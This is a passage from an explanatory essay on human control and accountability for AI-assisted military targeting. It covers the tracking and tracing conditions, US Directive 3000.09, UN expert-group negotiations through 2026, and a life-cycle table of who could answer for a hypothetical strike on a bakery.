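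Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The presence of a baker is a reason not to bomb a building. The software tracks that reason if its score falls when the trucks outside are carrying flour, but not if it gives 87 per cent to any building with trucks outside.

Tracing means that a system's actions lead back to at least one person who both understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. Suppose the engineers knew that the software confused busy bakeries with weapons stores but assumed that officers would check, and the officer who ordered a strike had never heard of the problem. Tracing fails here because the engineers understood the system but felt no responsibility for the strike, while the officer felt responsible but didn't understand the system.

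On this account, meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to approve each action, and an officer's personal approval of a strike doesn't guarantee it. For example, a lock that stops aircraft from releasing bombs over a hospital can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is supervising it. Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command" because they think control requires close supervision, but their objection doesn't apply to this account, which has no such requirement.

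If an army meets both conditions, someone understands the system well enough to answer for it, so Matthias's responsibility gap is unlikely to arise. But the conditions are hard to test. Engineers can check whether a score falls when flour appears, but not whether they have thought of every reason that matters. Tracing also requires only one person who understands the system, and that person might work for a foreign contractor and never have to face the family.

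### What the American rules require

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

American officials preferred "judgment" to "control" because a person can have control of a weapon without exercising much judgement. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, they described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively approves the strikes it recommends. A commander can also exercise judgement with less control, by thinking carefully about a target and then launching a missile that steers itself.

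The directive doesn't specify what level of human judgement is appropriate, and officials say this depends on the weapon, the setting and the task. It does require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. But because the directive sets no minimum level of judgement, a commander accused of exercising too little could argue that it was appropriate in the circumstances. The directive also applies to weapons, and it's unclear whether a program that only helps staff plan strikes is one.

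### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, described the main legal dispute in a Reuters story. The existing laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Some states think this leaves gaps in accountability, so they want new rules.

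The group's drafts moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned weapons that operate without such judgement and control. But states disagreed about what the phrase meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions that In den Bosch asked them, including whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. If they can, a commander who chooses an area and a time for the weapon might satisfy the requirement without knowing about any particular target.

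According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a later draft moved the phrase from the part about existing law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons. The move matters because existing law already binds states, while a new obligation would bind only those that accepted it.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a sentence in the drafts recognising that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. In August the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, along with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime. Such control is necessary but not enough, because a court would still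 need proof of what the person in control knew.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after some late changes. The following week, in a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Turkish delegate and In den Bosch both spoke by then of "control and human judgment". That word order no longer makes it explicit that the control must be human. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye added that the phrase set no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form.

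EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the description depends on capability, it might include sensors and analysis software that could feed a weapon's choice of target. It may also fit a network that normally waits for an officer's approval but can run without it. It doesn't include software that can only recommend, even if the officer adds little to the recommendations, so the report covers less of the officer's work than one might hope.

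On 21 November the treaty's 128 members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and Russia considered existing law sufficient, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. A mandate to write a text is progress compared with two more years of discussion alone, but in the meantime commanders have only existing law.

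### Responsibility over a system's whole life

Most of these rules concern the moment when someone uses force, but other people have already made many of the important choices by then. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, therefore consider human agency across a system's whole life cycle. They observe that the principles governments have proposed so far, at the UN and elsewhere, overlap and aren't binding. In the operations room, a life-cycle approach might look like this.

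| Stage | A choice that affected the bakery | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Showing two images and hiding the other eleven buildings | Lead engineer |
| Testing | Leaving bakeries out of the test cases | Head of the testing agency |
| Purchase | Accepting software that keeps no record of what it left out | Procurement official |
| Deployment | Setting the pace and the number of reviewers | General |
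| Use | Approving the strike without asking for the video | Officer on duty |
| Maintenance | Not retesting the software after an update | Technical commander |
| Review | Recording an earlier mistake without correcting its cause | Investigating officer |

A list like this helps when reasonable choices fit together badly, because the general can see that the testing agency never tried the software on bakeries. It applies equally to decision support and autonomous weapons, since it doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine takes the final step.

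Seven people who share responsibility may each feel only one-seventh responsible. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* warns that fast targeting systems may separate the chain of command from the chain of accountability. A long list of responsible people could make that worse if most of them are civilians outside the general's command. Garcia-Godinez's point about the gang helps, because it allows several people to each be fully to blame for the same death. But it applies to people who intentionally took part in a joint action, and an engineer who chose an image layout three years earlier might fairly deny having joined in a strike.

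It may be more realistic to give each person on the list a limited duty they can perform. The lead engineer would have to tell the testers what the screen leaves out, the testers would have to tell the general which buildings the software confuses, and the general would have to set a pace that gives officers time to check for those mistakes. Each duty would produce a document with a date and a name on it. If the army waits until after the strike to ask for these documents, the engineer may have changed jobs, the software may have been updated several times, and the officer's approval may be the only record with a name on it.
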